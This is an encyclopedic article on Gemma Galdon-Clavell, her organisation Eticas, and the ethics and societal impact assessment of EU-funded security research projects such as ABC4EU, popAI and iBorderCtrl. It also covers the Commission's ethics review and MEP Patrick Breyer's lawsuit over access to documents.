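# Gemma Galdon-Clavell, Eticas and the assessment of ethics and societal impact in EU security research

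## Eticas, its founder and the EU security research programmes

Gemma Galdon-Clavell (born in Mataró, Catalonia, in 1976) is a policy analyst who works on the social, ethical and legal effects of technology. She founded Eticas, a Barcelona organisation that joined EU-funded research projects to study how their technology would affect people and society. The projects dealt with automatic passport gates, the papers people need to obtain a passport, artificial intelligence in policing, and sensors for emergency crews. Galdon-Clavell later published a method for algorithmic auditing, the inspection of automated systems in the setting where people use them. In 2021 she criticised the EU's arrangements for checking the ethics of the research it funds.

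### From surveillance cameras to Eticas

Galdon-Clavell first researched security cameras. She completed her doctorate on surveillance, security and urban policy at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in early 2012, with the thesis *Per què la videovigilància?* ("Why video surveillance?"). In an article drawn from the thesis, she asked why cameras had spread in Spain and gained the support of residents, politicians and police, when most serious evaluations had cast doubt on whether they worked. She looked for the answer in wider economic and political processes. An earlier article, *The political economy of surveillance in the (wannabe) global city* (Galdon, 2011), examined Barcelona, which had until then installed its cameras only in the city centre. She argued that commercial ties between public and private bodies could not explain such choices alone, and that researchers also had to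 consider what people hoped the cameras would do.

In the later project work, this kind of question concerns desirability, which means whether a technology meets a real need and is worth having, given the alternatives. The companion term, acceptability, means whether the people affected would accept it. People may accept a camera network that isn't desirable, which is roughly the puzzle in the thesis.

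Before and around the time of her doctorate, Galdon-Clavell worked at the Transnational Institute, the United Nations training institute UNITAR and the Catalan Institute for Public Security, and she directed the security policy programme at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. The profile *Gemma Galdon Clavell*, from the European research network COST TU1203, describes her as a founding partner at Eticas Research & Consulting and a researcher in the sociology department of the Universitat de Barcelona.

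Eticas has had two legal forms, a limited company called Eticas Research and Consulting SL and the Eticas Foundation, which promotes research and public awareness. By April 2019 Galdon-Clavell was running both, according to the city magazine Barcelona Metròpolis. The company took part in the two older projects described below. The foundation announced the two newer ones, but its announcement also mentions "Eticas Consulting", so it is unclear which entity did the work.

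She has also worked for the funder, the European Commission. The biography attached to Galdon-Clavell (2021), in *The EU's R&D process*, describes her as a scientific and ethics expert at the Commission's research directorate and also lists research contracts from the Commission. So she knew the system both as an adviser to the Commission and through the grants her organisation received from it.

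### How the EU pays for security research

The EU funds research through framework programmes that last several years. The seventh, FP7, ran from 2007 to 2013, and its successor, Horizon 2020, ran from 2014 to 2020 with a budget of almost €80 billion. Both had a strand for security research, and projects under both continued for years after the programmes' closing dates.

The Commission publishes a call for proposals divided into topics, each describing the work wanted and the effect it should have. Companies, universities and public bodies then form a consortium, choose one member as coordinator and apply together. If they win, they divide the project into work packages, each with its own tasks, and submit deliverables, mostly reports, to the Commission.

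ABC4EU, an FP7 project on automated border control (ABC) gates, is an example of this arrangement. An ABC gate reads a passport and checks the traveller's face or fingerprints against it. The project was funded under a topic on making the gates better and more uniform. According to CORDIS, the Commission's project database, the Spanish technology company Indra coordinated the consortium. Its members included the gate and biometrics firms Vision-Box, Dermalog and Cognitec, several universities, the interior ministries of Spain, Portugal and Romania, and the Estonian and Romanian border police. In one work package, the consortium gathered border guards' requirements for the gates. A deliverable from that work package sets out which steps of a border check a machine could take over.

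Such a group can build a gate and test it at an airport, but it is less well placed to work out what the gate will mean for a traveller whose fingerprints will not scan. The topic required attention to that too. In the *Final Report Summary* for ABC4EU on CORDIS, the consortium says the Commission wanted "compliance with European societal values, citizen's rights including privacy and acceptability". This is why there is an ethics partner, a member paid to assess the project's ethical, legal and social effects from inside. The consortium also considered privacy, ethics and social acceptability for a practical reason, "to ensure the success of the project". An ethics partner may therefore find that its colleagues want help getting a technology accepted, while it is asking whether anyone should build it.

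Eticas received €647,854 of the roughly €12.0 million that the EU contributed to ABC4EU. This was about 5% of the total and more than the five ministries and police bodies received together (about €567,000).

Other consortia made similar arrangements. FIDELITY, another FP7 project on electronic passports, counted "ethical-sociological-legal experts" among its members, according to CORDIS. The role has since become something of a specialism. In March 2026 the Institute of Philosophy & Technology, a non-profit in Athens, was advertising itself to new consortia as a "dedicated ethics work package partner".

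### Review, assessment and audit

An ethics review is the funder's own check of a project. Independent experts examine the proposal before the Commission signs the grant, and sometimes check again while the work is under way. The Commission can attach binding conditions or stop the project by refusing the money. The review covers only the research, and other rules apply when a border force later buys the finished gate.

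A societal impact assessment is a study of a technology's likely effects on people and society, carried out while the technology is being designed. In these projects, ethics partners did the assessments. They could recommend changes and warn their colleagues, but they had no veto. They were also funded by the same grant as the developers, so they too would have lost income if the project had ended early. More recent guidance involves more people. In TRANSCEND's toolbox for security technologies (2024), for instance, citizens and civil society groups take part in the assessment, which continues throughout the innovation process.

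An algorithmic audit examines an algorithmic system in the setting where it is used, to find out how it works and whom it affects. The system's owner may commission the audit, or outsiders may carry it out without the owner's help. Eticas and Barcelona's Pompeu Fabra University audited a language-processing system in the city's social services, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Deep learning for social services for the Barcelona City Council*. Auditors can publish damaging findings, but only the system's owner, a regulator or a court can decide to switch it off.

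### The documented projects

Four EU security projects have a documented link to Eticas. The evidence is better for the two older ones, ABC4EU and ORIGINS (a project on identity papers). The Commission's database lists the company as a participant in both and records what it received. Eticas Foundation also claims both projects on its *Migration* page.

| Project | Dates | Funding | Purpose | Eticas' recorded role |
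|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC4EU | From January 2014, planned for four years | FP7; about €12.0m from the EU | Make ABC gates more uniform and test them at borders | Participant; received €647,854 |
| ORIGINS | December 2014 to November 2016 | FP7; about €1.7m from the EU | Secure the documents used to obtain passports | Participant; received €125,039 |
| popAI | October 2021 to September 2023 | Horizon 2020; €1.6m | Build trust in police use of AI and give ethical guidance on it | Partner by its own account; did not coordinate |
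| TeamAware | May 2021 to April 2024 | Horizon 2020 research and innovation action | Give first responders a shared live picture of an emergency | Partner by its own account; one participant has its postcode |

The EU contributions for the first two projects are the sums of the amounts listed for each partner. The ABC4EU total is consistent with the budget of €16.8 million, 70% of it from the EU, listed on the *ABC4EU* page of Laurea, a Finnish university of applied sciences that took part.

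CORDIS lists Eticas as a participant in ORIGINS, but the partner list on the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch's own site (Busch, in *ORIGINS*) has an organisation called CSSC instead. CSSC appears between the Latvian interior ministry and the Institute of Baltic Studies, where Eticas appears in the official list. Most likely Eticas replaced CSSC and Busch's page kept the original line-up.

popAI needs more care. The Eticas Foundation wrote that the project would bring experts together for 24 months "under Eticas Consulting Coordination and Support Action", which sounds as if Eticas ran it. "Coordination and support action" is in fact the name of a type of EU grant, for networking and guidance as opposed to building technology. The coordinator was in Agia Paraskevi, Greece, according to CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence in law enforcement*. Galdon-Clavell's own involvement is on firmer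 ground, since CORDIS lists her among six authors of a 2023 paper on the project's methodology. The dates and the sum in the table come from TU Eindhoven. The consortium called popAI the first EU security research project dedicated to the ethical, social and organisational side of AI in law enforcement, in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, so here ethics was the subject of the whole project and not a work package inside an engineering one.

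The foundation stated that it was working on TeamAware. CORDIS's *Advanced technology to help first responders* lists one participant at 08001 Barcelona, the postcode of the Eticas company in both FP7 projects. Together, these make it very likely that Eticas took part, though its role is not clear from either source.

Galdon-Clavell's 2021 biography says she led research as principal investigator in more than ten large projects. The four projects identified here are well short of that number, and other organisations coordinated all of them. The claim may still be right, because a principal investigator can lead one organisation's team in a project that another coordinates. The biography also mentions work for the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and the Open Society Foundations, which might not appear in a database of framework programme projects. But it does not list the ten projects,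 so the only support for the number is her own statement.

### ORIGINS: the papers behind the passport

People use breeder documents, typically birth certificates, to obtain other identity documents. Electronic passports carry a chip with biometric data and are hard to forge, but most birth certificates are not hard to forge, and a forged one can get its holder a genuine passport. The ORIGINS project aimed to close this gap. Morpho, a French identity technology company, coordinated it from December 2014 to November 2016, according to the *ORIGINS* page of da/sec, a partner research group at the Darmstadt university of applied sciences.

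The partners interviewed national authorities about how they issue passports, and the answers partly undercut the project's premise. They report in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on ORIGINS that many countries do not rely much on breeder documents, because officials can check an applicant against a central register. Most interviewees saw electronic records replacing paper, and there was no general enthusiasm for spending money on better certificates. No one had reliable figures on how many passports fraudsters obtain using breeder documents. The project's longest-lasting result was a working group at CEN, the European standards body. Biometric Update's *Europe working on breeder ID documents standardization to improve trust* describes standardisation as still in progress in 2024.

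The ethical, societal and legal study was one of twelve objectives, and its published summary has a privacy part and a societal part. The privacy part lists seven dangers, including function creep (data collected for one purpose being used for another), abuse of large central registers, and employers or shops demanding to see the documents. It recommends privacy and data protection impact assessments at the design, development and implementation stages. The societal part is much more favourable to collecting data. It supports putting fingerprints on birth certificates, provided the data is stored on a secure card that the holder controls, and advises countries without a universal database of identity documents to consider building one. It also treats acceptability as a matter of weighing expected security benefits against privacy risks, which experts can do without consulting passport applicants,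 although it cites earlier research that found strong support for a central database.

Neither part carries an author's name, and most of the project's content is classified "EU restricted". The public documents do not show who produced which part, so Galdon-Clavell's work on cameras is not enough reason to credit Eticas with the warnings and someone else with the database.

### TeamAware: sensors for first responders

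TeamAware was another engineering project. Its consortium had 24 organisations from 13 countries, with SIMAVI of Romania coordinating the administration and HAVELSAN of Turkey the technical work, according to Eucentre's *Team Awareness Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence and Augmented Reality*. Fire, rescue and police crews often arrive at an emergency with equipment that cannot share data. The partners wanted to combine data from drone-mounted, wearable and external sensors into one live picture, which a control-room operator could see and crews could view through augmented reality displays.

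Some of the sensors were for detecting hazards such as toxic chemicals, gunshots and explosions, and others were for monitoring people. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on TeamAware lists objectives that include detecting human speech and whistling in the area, monitoring each responder's health, movements and location, and gathering information from citizens through social media. A firefighter might welcome a monitor that detects a collapse and still object to an employer keeping the readings. People near the scene, whose voices or posts the system could pick up, would have had little chance to consent.

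CORDIS's *Team Awareness Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence and Augmented Reality* lists the consortium's set of legal and ethical guidelines, two versions of a handbook on legal, ethical and societal issues for partners and decision-makers, and two "Acceptability and Desirability Assessments", one at mid-term and one at the end. The list gives no authors. Eticas is a plausible author of the assessments because the ethics work package in ABC4EU had used the same pair of terms years earlier, but this is weak evidence, since other ethics partners could have used them too.

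## How societal impact was assessed inside the projects

The most detailed public record of Eticas' work inside a consortium comes from ABC4EU, the passport gate project. Its partners also wanted to prepare the gates for the Entry/Exit System, a planned EU database recording when non-EU travellers enter and leave. They tried out prototypes at Madrid and Lisbon airports and the port of Algeciras, then tested revised versions at Lisbon, Algeciras and Calafat, a land crossing in Romania.

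### The first work package

The project's first work package covered the legal, social and ethical side. In the final report on CORDIS, the consortium lists five tasks that came before any assessment of the gates themselves:

1. The team reviewed the law on borders, privacy and data protection, both at EU level and in selected member states.
2. It studied earlier automated border systems in Europe and elsewhere, to learn what problems they had met and what harm bad management might cause.
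3. It examined acceptability and feasibility, using published research and suggestions from civil society groups.
4. It tried to anticipate externalities and social costs, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who buy and sell the gates. To do this it drew up "impact maps" of the points where a function of the device touches a guaranteed right. A fingerprint reader, for instance, raises a question of equal treatment when a traveller has no readable fingerprints.
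5. It combined the results into a methodology that developers could use while designing the gates.

At this stage the team was judging acceptability from documents. Travellers came in later, once there were prototypes for them to try.

The consortium credits the five tasks to the work package without naming a partner. Eticas probably led them, since the consortium names it for much of the later work, and Galdon Clavell and Duboc (2016) write in *Tailoring responsible data management solutions to specific data-intensive technologies* that Eticas leads an "Ethical Work Package" in several FP7 projects.

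The team first tried the methodology on another work package, which designed the gates' workflow. It then assessed the system architecture, the subsystems and the pilots, and finished with an overall report. The methodology was also the basis for training the project's designers and engineers in privacy and societal impact. The consortium neither describes the training sessions in its final report nor gives an example of an engineer who worked differently afterwards.

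### Four dimensions, one gate

The assessment grouped its questions into four dimensions: desirability, acceptability, ethics and data management. Galdon Clavell and Frowd (2015), who both worked at Eticas, define these most fully in *Using Societal Impact Assessment (SIA) to Improve Technological Development in the Field*. They present ABC4EU as a chance to consider societal impact from the start of a technology's development. Their sample questions are easiest to follow when applied to a single gate that an airport is considering installing.

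To judge desirability, an assessor defines the problem, weighs the social and economic benefits against the drawbacks, and keeps open the option of doing little or nothing. For the gate, this means asking whether it saves the airport money or the traveller time, and whether the saving is worth the price. The answer depends largely on how much supervision the gate needs. If one officer can supervise several gates, the airport may need fewer staff, but if travellers keep getting stuck, it pays for both the machines and the officers. In a later article, the Eticas Foundation also gave a security reason for keeping someone nearby, which is that a person at an unstaffed gate might fool the fingerprint reader with a silicone finger.

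Acceptability involves public debate and consent. Travellers should know what the gate does and use it of their own free will, and the operator should be able to say how it measured public opinion. Galdon Clavell and Frowd also include proportionality here, meaning that a check must not be excessive for the problem it addresses. For the airport, the design choice is the fallback. Travellers who dislike the gate or are rejected by it need a staffed desk, and consent means little if that desk has an hour's queue. They list the fallback under ethics, as a matter of the traveller's autonomy, and ask whether it is "of equal quality", but it plainly bears on acceptability too.

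Ethics refers to the values behind the technology, including freedom of movement, equality and access for people with disabilities or little social power. The authors say designers must justify the gate by explaining what risks they are creating and whom it is supposed to protect. A wheelchair user needs enough room between the doors and a camera at the right height, and a blind traveller needs instructions that don't depend on a screen. In a call for research proposals for 2026 on CORDIS, the Commission still describes schemes for faster border crossing as hard to use for families, people with disabilities and people with weaker digital skills.

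Data management includes complying with privacy law, collecting less data and giving people a way to have their data corrected or deleted. A border gate can compare a traveller's fingerprint with the copy on the passport chip and erase the scan immediately, or it can send the fingerprint to a central database, where other authorities may later search it for purposes the traveller does not know about.

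Galdon Clavell and Frowd give no rule for combining the four sets of answers. A gate might be popular, be accessible and handle data carefully while costing far more than it saves, and the people running the project would have to decide what to do about it. Galdon Clavell and Duboc were more ambitious. They complained that existing methods either neglected the needs of data-intensive security technology or stopped at recommendations. They wanted to translate societal concerns into technical specifications, so by their standard a successful assessment should have a visible effect on the technology itself.

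### What the assessment found in ABC4EU

In its first assessment, which examined the workflow design before the pilots, the ethics team found little evidence so far that the gates improved security, saved money or made crossing more convenient. This finding concerned the desirability of the gates. The team also found no specific legal basis for automated border checks, and it saw a conflict with the rule that guards should not systematically check EU citizens against security databases. The consortium marked these issues for further analysis in later work packages and continued the project.

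To prepare the fieldwork, Eticas then sent the partners a questionnaire about their part in the pilots, and designed a survey of travellers and a scheme for observing them at the gates. The survey covered acceptability, desirability, how well the system worked and how well it suited vulnerable groups. Other partners added questions. The team collected 39 surveys in the preliminary tests and 217 in the final ones. Eticas compared the answers with the opinions of border guards and with earlier projects, and looked for links between acceptability and travellers' social characteristics. The final report gives no figures for those links. They would be tentative anyway, because the three sites (an airport, a seaport and a land border) averaged about 72 respondents each.

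One reported result is that travellers liked the idea of opening the gates to non-EU citizens, because they felt it was unfair that these passengers could not avoid the queue. But the people trying the system had agreed to take part, and the first trials recruited only holders of electronic travel documents. People who distrusted the gates or lacked these documents therefore had less chance to give their views.

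The design changed between the two rounds of pilots. In the first round, the enrolment process could not handle people who had missing fingers or a medical condition that prevented a scan. In the final version, these people could register without fingerprints, either permanently or until their next entry. The developers also added a monitoring station, where a guard could follow the enrolment, step in to help and grant the exemption. These changes are very close to what the four dimensions require, since they provide a fallback, access for people with disabilities and a guard who can intervene.

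However, the consortium attributes the exemption to what it learned in the first pilots and does not mention the ethics assessment. Eticas was surveying and observing travellers at those pilots, so its staff may have noticed the problem or pressed for the solution, but there is no record that they did.

Other changes had other causes. The final gates requested a fingerprint only when the face match was too weak to accept but too strong to reject, which spared many travellers a scan. This method came from work on combining biometric checks, though the researchers who chose it did consider whether operators could use it in a way that respected privacy. The final entry-exit software also linked more information than before, grouping all of a traveller's passports and visas under one account and showing guards their past crossings.

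New legislation had a much clearer effect. In April 2016 the Commission dropped its plan for a central registered traveller programme (a fast track for travellers the authorities have vetted in advance) and proposed voluntary national schemes instead. Atos, the partner building that part of the system, spent a month working out the consequences with the other partners and then changed its software. The public record shows no change to the gates, or to the rest of the system, that the consortium traced to the ethics assessments. The closest is a remark that the requirements for the national scheme and for guards' handheld devices were "enforcing the social and ethical aspects from WP1", the first work package, with no example of a requirement that came from it.

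The ethics work had a more visible effect on the pilots. Eticas wrote and translated consent forms, helped draft the notice to Spain's data protection authority, and monitored such notices in all three countries. At the Romanian police's request, it also drew up a non-disclosure agreement for the Calafat tests. Most of this work protected trial participants rather than the far larger number of people who would use such gates afterwards. The final assessment looked beyond the trials in one respect, by analysing how the system might affect border guards' labour rights.

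### Galdon-Clavell's own conclusions

Galdon-Clavell was blunter under her own name. In *Protect rights at automated borders*, a comment in Nature (Galdon Clavell, 2017), she wrote that the EU's main concerns at the border were technology and finance and that human rights received little consideration. She declared that she directed a company funded to research related issues. Her evidence went well beyond ABC4EU. In the full text, which DataEthics republished, she describes three years of research with the Commission, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and the security industry. Eticas surveyed more than 1,500 passengers, held focus groups with guards at two airports, and observed and interviewed people at 18 border crossings, embassies and visa offices.

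Her central legal argument repeats a concern from the ABC4EU assessment. At the time, the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's rulebook for its external borders, allowed guards to check EU citizens against security databases only on a "non-systematic basis", but a machine checks everyone. EU Regulation 2017/458, adopted in March 2017, made such checks the general rule. This removed the legal conflict but did not address her objection that automated borders treat every traveller as a possible threat.

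The other conclusions come from the fieldwork. Frequent travellers, usually affluent and comfortable with technology, passed through the gates easily, while older and occasional travellers were wary of them and often found the signs confusing. People could pay for priority lanes and preregister for quicker checks, which she saw as the beginning of a two-tier border. Travellers can argue with a guard who wrongly suspects them, but they had no comparable way to challenge a machine that wrongly flagged them. Guards had too little training to help, and the gates had reduced them to managing queues.

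Some of the findings favoured the machines. Travellers told Eticas that a gate felt less aggressive than an official and seemed less likely to discriminate. Guards also liked the gate's neutrality, although they still thought people were better at noticing suspicious behaviour. In one kind of failure, a gate mistook a portrait on a T-shirt for the traveller's face.

The comment gives no percentages, so readers cannot tell how common any of these experiences were. The sample also had gaps, because many elderly passengers declined the questionnaire and Eticas could not get into VIP areas or priority lanes. Still, the complaint about redress does not depend on the survey, because it concerns whether a procedure for correcting mistakes exists.

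She recommended channels of redress, better training and signs, a review of staffing, and assessments that cover guards and society as well as travellers. She did not call for airports to remove the gates. Even in a piece written outside the consortium, she treated the lack of serious assessment as a reason to improve smart borders before introducing them more widely.

### popAI: assessing a whole field

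While ABC4EU examined a gate, popAI covered the use of AI in policing as a whole, including predictive tools, video surveillance, drones and police hacking. Its partners mapped what the technologies do and linked each function to legal, ethical, social and organisational issues. They also studied past controversies and wrote future scenarios. The deliverables listed on CORDIS include separate white papers for police forces, civil society and technology developers, and a report on how people and machines work together at the police station.

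Citizens had more ways to take part in popAI than travellers had in ABC4EU. The European Citizen Action Service (2024), a partner in the project, describes an internet search for public discussion of police AI, an online exercise that gathered people's opinions and proposed solutions, and workshops called policy labs. The project also planned an ethics toolbox with practical measures that police forces could use to assess their own tools. According to CORDIS, the toolbox in the final version of popAI's online hub consists of educational videos, an interactive version of the taxonomy and short briefs on the technologies.

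Researchers who assess a whole field can ask whether police need a type of tool before anyone has spent years building one. But they have no particular design to change, so their findings have an effect only if a police force, developer or legislator acts on them. popAI's official aims also leaned towards adoption. They included building trust, helping to put ethical AI into practice and preparing the way for a European AI hub for police. None of its eight objectives was to identify tools that police should do without, although individual reports could still have done so.

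Eticas' share of this work is hard to isolate because the list of deliverables does not show which partner produced which report. Galdon-Clavell co-wrote *The popAI methodology for systemising knowledge on the ethical use of AI* (2023), but this shows only that she contributed to the account of the project's method. Her name is not on any of the other six publications in the official list, and there is no basis for crediting Eticas in particular with the taxonomy, the policy labs or the toolbox.

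### The "acceptance engineering" objection

In the year ABC4EU started, Fritz (2014) asked more generally, in *Enhancing the EU's Security Industrial Policy through Societal Impact Assessment?*, whether impact assessment was turning into "acceptance engineering", a way of getting the public to put up with products that companies had already decided to make. Fritz was criticising the Commission's 2012 action plan for the security industry. In that plan, the Commission treated public resistance as a commercial problem, since companies might invest in technologies that people would then reject. It proposed to test societal impact during research and development, expecting that acceptance would follow.

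Fritz could not find the step that explained why testing a product should make people accept it. The test might reveal harm and lead the developers to change the product, which would give people a better reason to accept it. But redesign costs money, and the plan was meant to avoid wasting money. The cheaper possibility, which Fritz called "acceptance by persuasion", is that the developers change nothing and reassure people by telling them an assessment was done.

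Fritz's answer came from ASSERT, an EU-funded project on methods for assessing the societal impact of security research. In their final report on CORDIS, its partners warned that assessment could become a "legitimacy apparatus" for selling technology. They wanted its findings to be able to change a project's goals and results, and Fritz adds that in extreme cases the project should be abandoned. The ASSERT team also asked that assessment start early and that researchers be open about its limits and state whose security a project improves and whose it doesn't. They wanted the people affected to have a part in decisions as far as possible, not just be consulted once as a formality.

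ABC4EU met some of these conditions. The ethics work started in the first year, continued through every stage and included travellers' opinions. But travellers only answered questions, while some border authorities were partners in the consortium and those outside it had an advisory board. An online forum for public discussion of privacy and the law closed halfway through the project for lack of interest. The consulting firm PwC revised one requirements document partly to "favour the acceptance of the ABC system", which suggests an effort to persuade. The ethics team found little evidence of any benefit, the most serious finding on record, but the project went ahead with its pilots as planned.

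Separating desirability from acceptability offers some protection against this. If an assessor has only one heading, "acceptance", travellers' satisfaction can make up for a weak case for the gates. Two headings show both that travellers liked the gates and that there was little evidence of benefits. Galdon Clavell and Frowd's option of doing nothing also gives an assessor a legitimate way to advise against a product, though the distinction cannot make anyone follow that advice.

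The EU continued to fund research into acceptance. Slides from a later project, PERSONA, published by the transparency site FragDenStaat, quote a Commission call on border checks without gates. The Commission said that "societal and political acceptance" was necessary before the technology was introduced, and asked for ways to measure it. Read strictly, that would let the public reject the technology. METICOS, which ran from 2020 to 2023, was much closer to what Fritz had feared. According to eucrim's *Smart Border Control Technologies*, its researchers tried to predict whether people would accept smart border technology and to use the results to help spread gate-free systems.

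Fritz acknowledged that ASSERT's proposal also has a gap. Somebody must have the authority to change or stop a project, but neither Fritz nor the ASSERT team settled who. A consortium is unlikely to give one member the power to end everyone's funding. Fritz did raise the possibility of adapting the ethics review, an existing check that involved outsiders.

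## The funder's ethics review and the argument that it comes too late

The independent experts who carried out the Commission's ethics review could veto a project, at least on paper, while ethics partners could not. In April 2021 Galdon-Clavell argued that these experts see projects too late to use that power, and that experts should review the topics of research calls before the Commission publishes them.

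### How the review works

The Horizon 2020 regulation required funded research to comply with ethical principles, national and EU law, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *The Ethics Appraisal Scheme in Horizon 2020*, Karatzas (2015), who headed the Commission's research ethics office, presented the ethics review as the way to ensure compliance.

Applicants first completed a self-assessment, in which they declared whether their work raised ethical issues, for example by involving human participants or personal data. Applicants for security grants also answered three questions about societal impact. *How EU Security Research addressed/addresses/will address societal aspects and SSH* (2018), a set of slides from DG Migration and Home Affairs, the Commission department in charge of security research, lists these questions: whether the research meets a need of society, whether it benefits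 society, and whether it could have a negative impact, for instance by discriminating against particular groups. The question about need comes close to asking whether the technology is desirable, but the applicants wanted money to build it, and few would have answered that society didn't need it.

Only proposals in line for funding went to the ethics experts. The number of experts depended on how difficult the case looked. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Mechanisms to prevent unethical research and funding* (2021) gives the example of a 2020 call for staff exchanges. In that call, two experts read each proposal separately, and a panel of three to five took over if it needed a full assessment. The experts could clear a proposal, clear it with conditions or refuse clearance, which made it ineligible for funding. The consortium had to fulfil every condition. If a project raised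 serious concerns, the Commission also arranged checks and audits during the work.

Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, has kept this order but made the screening lighter. According to slides by the European Commission (2022), two experts still read the whole proposal and the self-assessment. For ordinary issues, they now mostly rely on the consortium to follow the law and don't write separate requirements, though they can insist on an independent ethics adviser or a later check. Serious or complex cases go to a full assessment, where a panel can still impose binding requirements. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (April 2026) describes the same sequence of self-assessment and then screening. The review therefore still starts with the proposal, not with the call that prompted it.

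### Galdon-Clavell's argument

Galdon-Clavell made her case in *The EU's R&D process*, which the debate site about:intel published on 15 April 2021. It has three premises:

1. The Commission settles the topics of its calls after long consultation with member states and others, but nobody carries out a final ethics review before it publishes them.
2. Ethics experts see only the projects that evaluators have already selected under those topics.
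3. By then the process is "too advanced for such projects to be rejected".

She concluded that experts should examine the topics themselves. They could then ask whether a topic might encourage tools for mass surveillance, or technologies that could be used without transparency or people's consent.

Her account of the topics is reasonably well supported. In the official descriptions, the review always starts with the proposal. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) who wrote for the same site a week later, also asked whether the EU should publish calls without an impact assessment and without consulting its Fundamental Rights Agency. Galdon-Clavell adds that anyone may suggest changes to draft topics, but that mostly companies and member states have the time to do so.

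The Commission did sometimes write ethics into its topics. Simmonds, Teichler and colleagues (2015), in *Final Evaluation of Security Research under the Seventh Framework Programme*, identify eleven FP7 projects in an area called "ethics and justice", which received €25.9 million from the EU. One, SAPIENT, developed an impact assessment for surveillance, including the principle that surveillance should be used only when there is no more cost-effective alternative. A reviewer could apply that principle to a draft topic. But these projects received less than 5% of the security programme's funding, and paying for ethics research did not subject the other topics to any check.

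The experts do see only proposals that have already been selected, although the Commission has not yet signed the grant agreement at that stage. The claim that they can no longer reject a proposal is much weaker, because the rules allow rejection and Breyer acknowledges that it is possible "in theory". He also notes that the Commission publishes nothing about the reviewers or the results, so outsiders cannot tell how many security projects the experts have rejected.

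Research on other parts of Horizon 2020 offers only limited evidence. In *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021) analysed 4,936 proposals for fellowships, training networks and European Research Council grants that had received conditional clearance. Experts routinely attached conditions, but the sample doesn't show how often they refused clearance because it includes only proposals that were conditionally cleared. Galdon-Clavell's premise is more plausible as a claim about what experts tend to do than about what the rules require, because experts who can attach conditions to a project that has already won its competition have an easy alternative to rejecting it.

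### INDECT and iBorderCtrl

One of Galdon-Clavell's two examples is INDECT, which received almost €11 million to develop an "intelligent information system" for observing and detecting threats to people's security in cities. By her account, it led to a debate in the European Parliament in 2009–10 about secrecy, ethics oversight and the aims of some security projects, and some media called it "Orwellian". INDECT dates from the FP7 years, before the Horizon 2020 procedure existed, so it is evidence that the worry is old but has little bearing on whether the newer review works.

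iBorderCtrl is the better test. Under a grant agreement from April 2016, its consortium developed a system in which an animated border guard on a screen would question travellers while software looked for signs of lying in their faces. Breyer writes that the system also searched police databases and travellers' Twitter accounts to calculate a risk score, and that the partners tested it in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. He puts the EU funding at €3.5 million. Galdon-Clavell gives €4.5 million, as does the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, in *EU: Court denies full transparency about emotion recognition*.

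This project had an independent ethics adviser, a report on the ethics of profiling and the risk of stigmatising people, and a review of the legal and ethical position across the EU, and it still went ahead. The civil liberties group Statewatch argues in *EU: Research ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022) that the approval of an automated lie detector casts doubt on whether the ethics review process can prevent such technologies at all.

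The scope of the ethics review may matter at least as much as its timing. The EU's Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed the grant, maintained that iBorderCtrl only tested technologies and would not produce a working system for real travellers. If ethics experts look mainly at how researchers treat their volunteers and handle data, a lie detector can pass at any stage, provided the volunteers consent and their data is safe.

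Reviewing topics would widen the scope, because a topic has no volunteers yet, leaving little to discuss except the technology and its purpose. It would also take fairly little work, since a single topic can attract many proposals. But topics are short, and a call for faster border checks need not mention lie detection. That might first appear in a consortium's proposal, so somebody would still have to consider the technology and its purpose then. An algorithmic audit comes even later, once there is a system to inspect.

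### What Breyer's lawsuit was about

Galdon-Clavell opens her article with a lawsuit over iBorderCtrl but misdates it. She writes that a German MEP submitted the complaint in early 2021. According to the EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the Italian text of its judgment, the MEP, Breyer, brought the case on 15 March 2019. The hearing was on 5 February 2021.

Her description is also misleading because Breyer's case was about access to documents. He did call the lie detector illegal and pseudo-scientific, as she quotes him, but he did not ask the court to rule on that. He had requested the project's papers in November 2018. Of the 15 documents the court lists, REA had refused 11 outright, including all four on ethics, arguing that releasing them would harm the consortium's commercial interests.

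On 15 December 2021 the General Court annulled part of this refusal. It found that REA had failed to decide on Breyer's request for the documents about the project's authorisation, and that it should have released the whole document about the ethics adviser and parts of the other three ethics reports. The court dismissed the rest of his claim. According to the English summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, REA could not withhold material on general questions that would arise whatever the system's design. It could withhold assessments of this particular project's legal and ethical implications, which anyone judging the quality of the ethics work would need.

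The court also accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such control technologies are desirable and should receive public money, but it thought people could do so using the results the consortium would publish. *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the recognition of a public interest. ARTICLE 19 later objected that there was no reason to postpone the discussion until deployment. Its objection closely resembles Galdon-Clavell's, but concerns the public rather than ethics experts.

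Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice, the higher EU court, dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. It did find two errors in the General Court's reasoning, which *Breyer Case*, by the law firm DeBandt, summarises. The General Court had pointed out that EU bodies and member states could obtain information about the results, but they must keep it confidential, so their access does not help the public. It had also relied on the consortium's duty to respect fundamental rights, which does not prove that the consortium complied. Neither error changed the outcome, because both points were additional to the main reasoning.

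Breyer published the released documents on the day of the ruling. He wrote in his press release, *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, that they proved everyone involved had known that using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. This is a litigant's interpretation of partly redacted documents. If he is right, the people running the project had ethical advice but no reason to act on it.

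### Accident or intention

Galdon-Clavell left open whether the weak oversight of security research was "a feature or a bug". If it is a bug, she wrote, the EU only needs to move the ethics review to an earlier stage. If it is intentional, there needs to be a broader debate about whether security research should have freedoms that medical research, for example, does not have.

The court case provides some evidence of intention. Breyer reports that REA's lawyer told the judges that EU research programmes deliberately avoid open access to protect participating companies' competitive advantages. But that reason is commercial, and the confidentiality rules and the timing of the ethics review apply to all of Horizon 2020. Applicants for security grants even had to answer extra questions. Security research may well have special latitude under other laws, but this procedure did not provide it.

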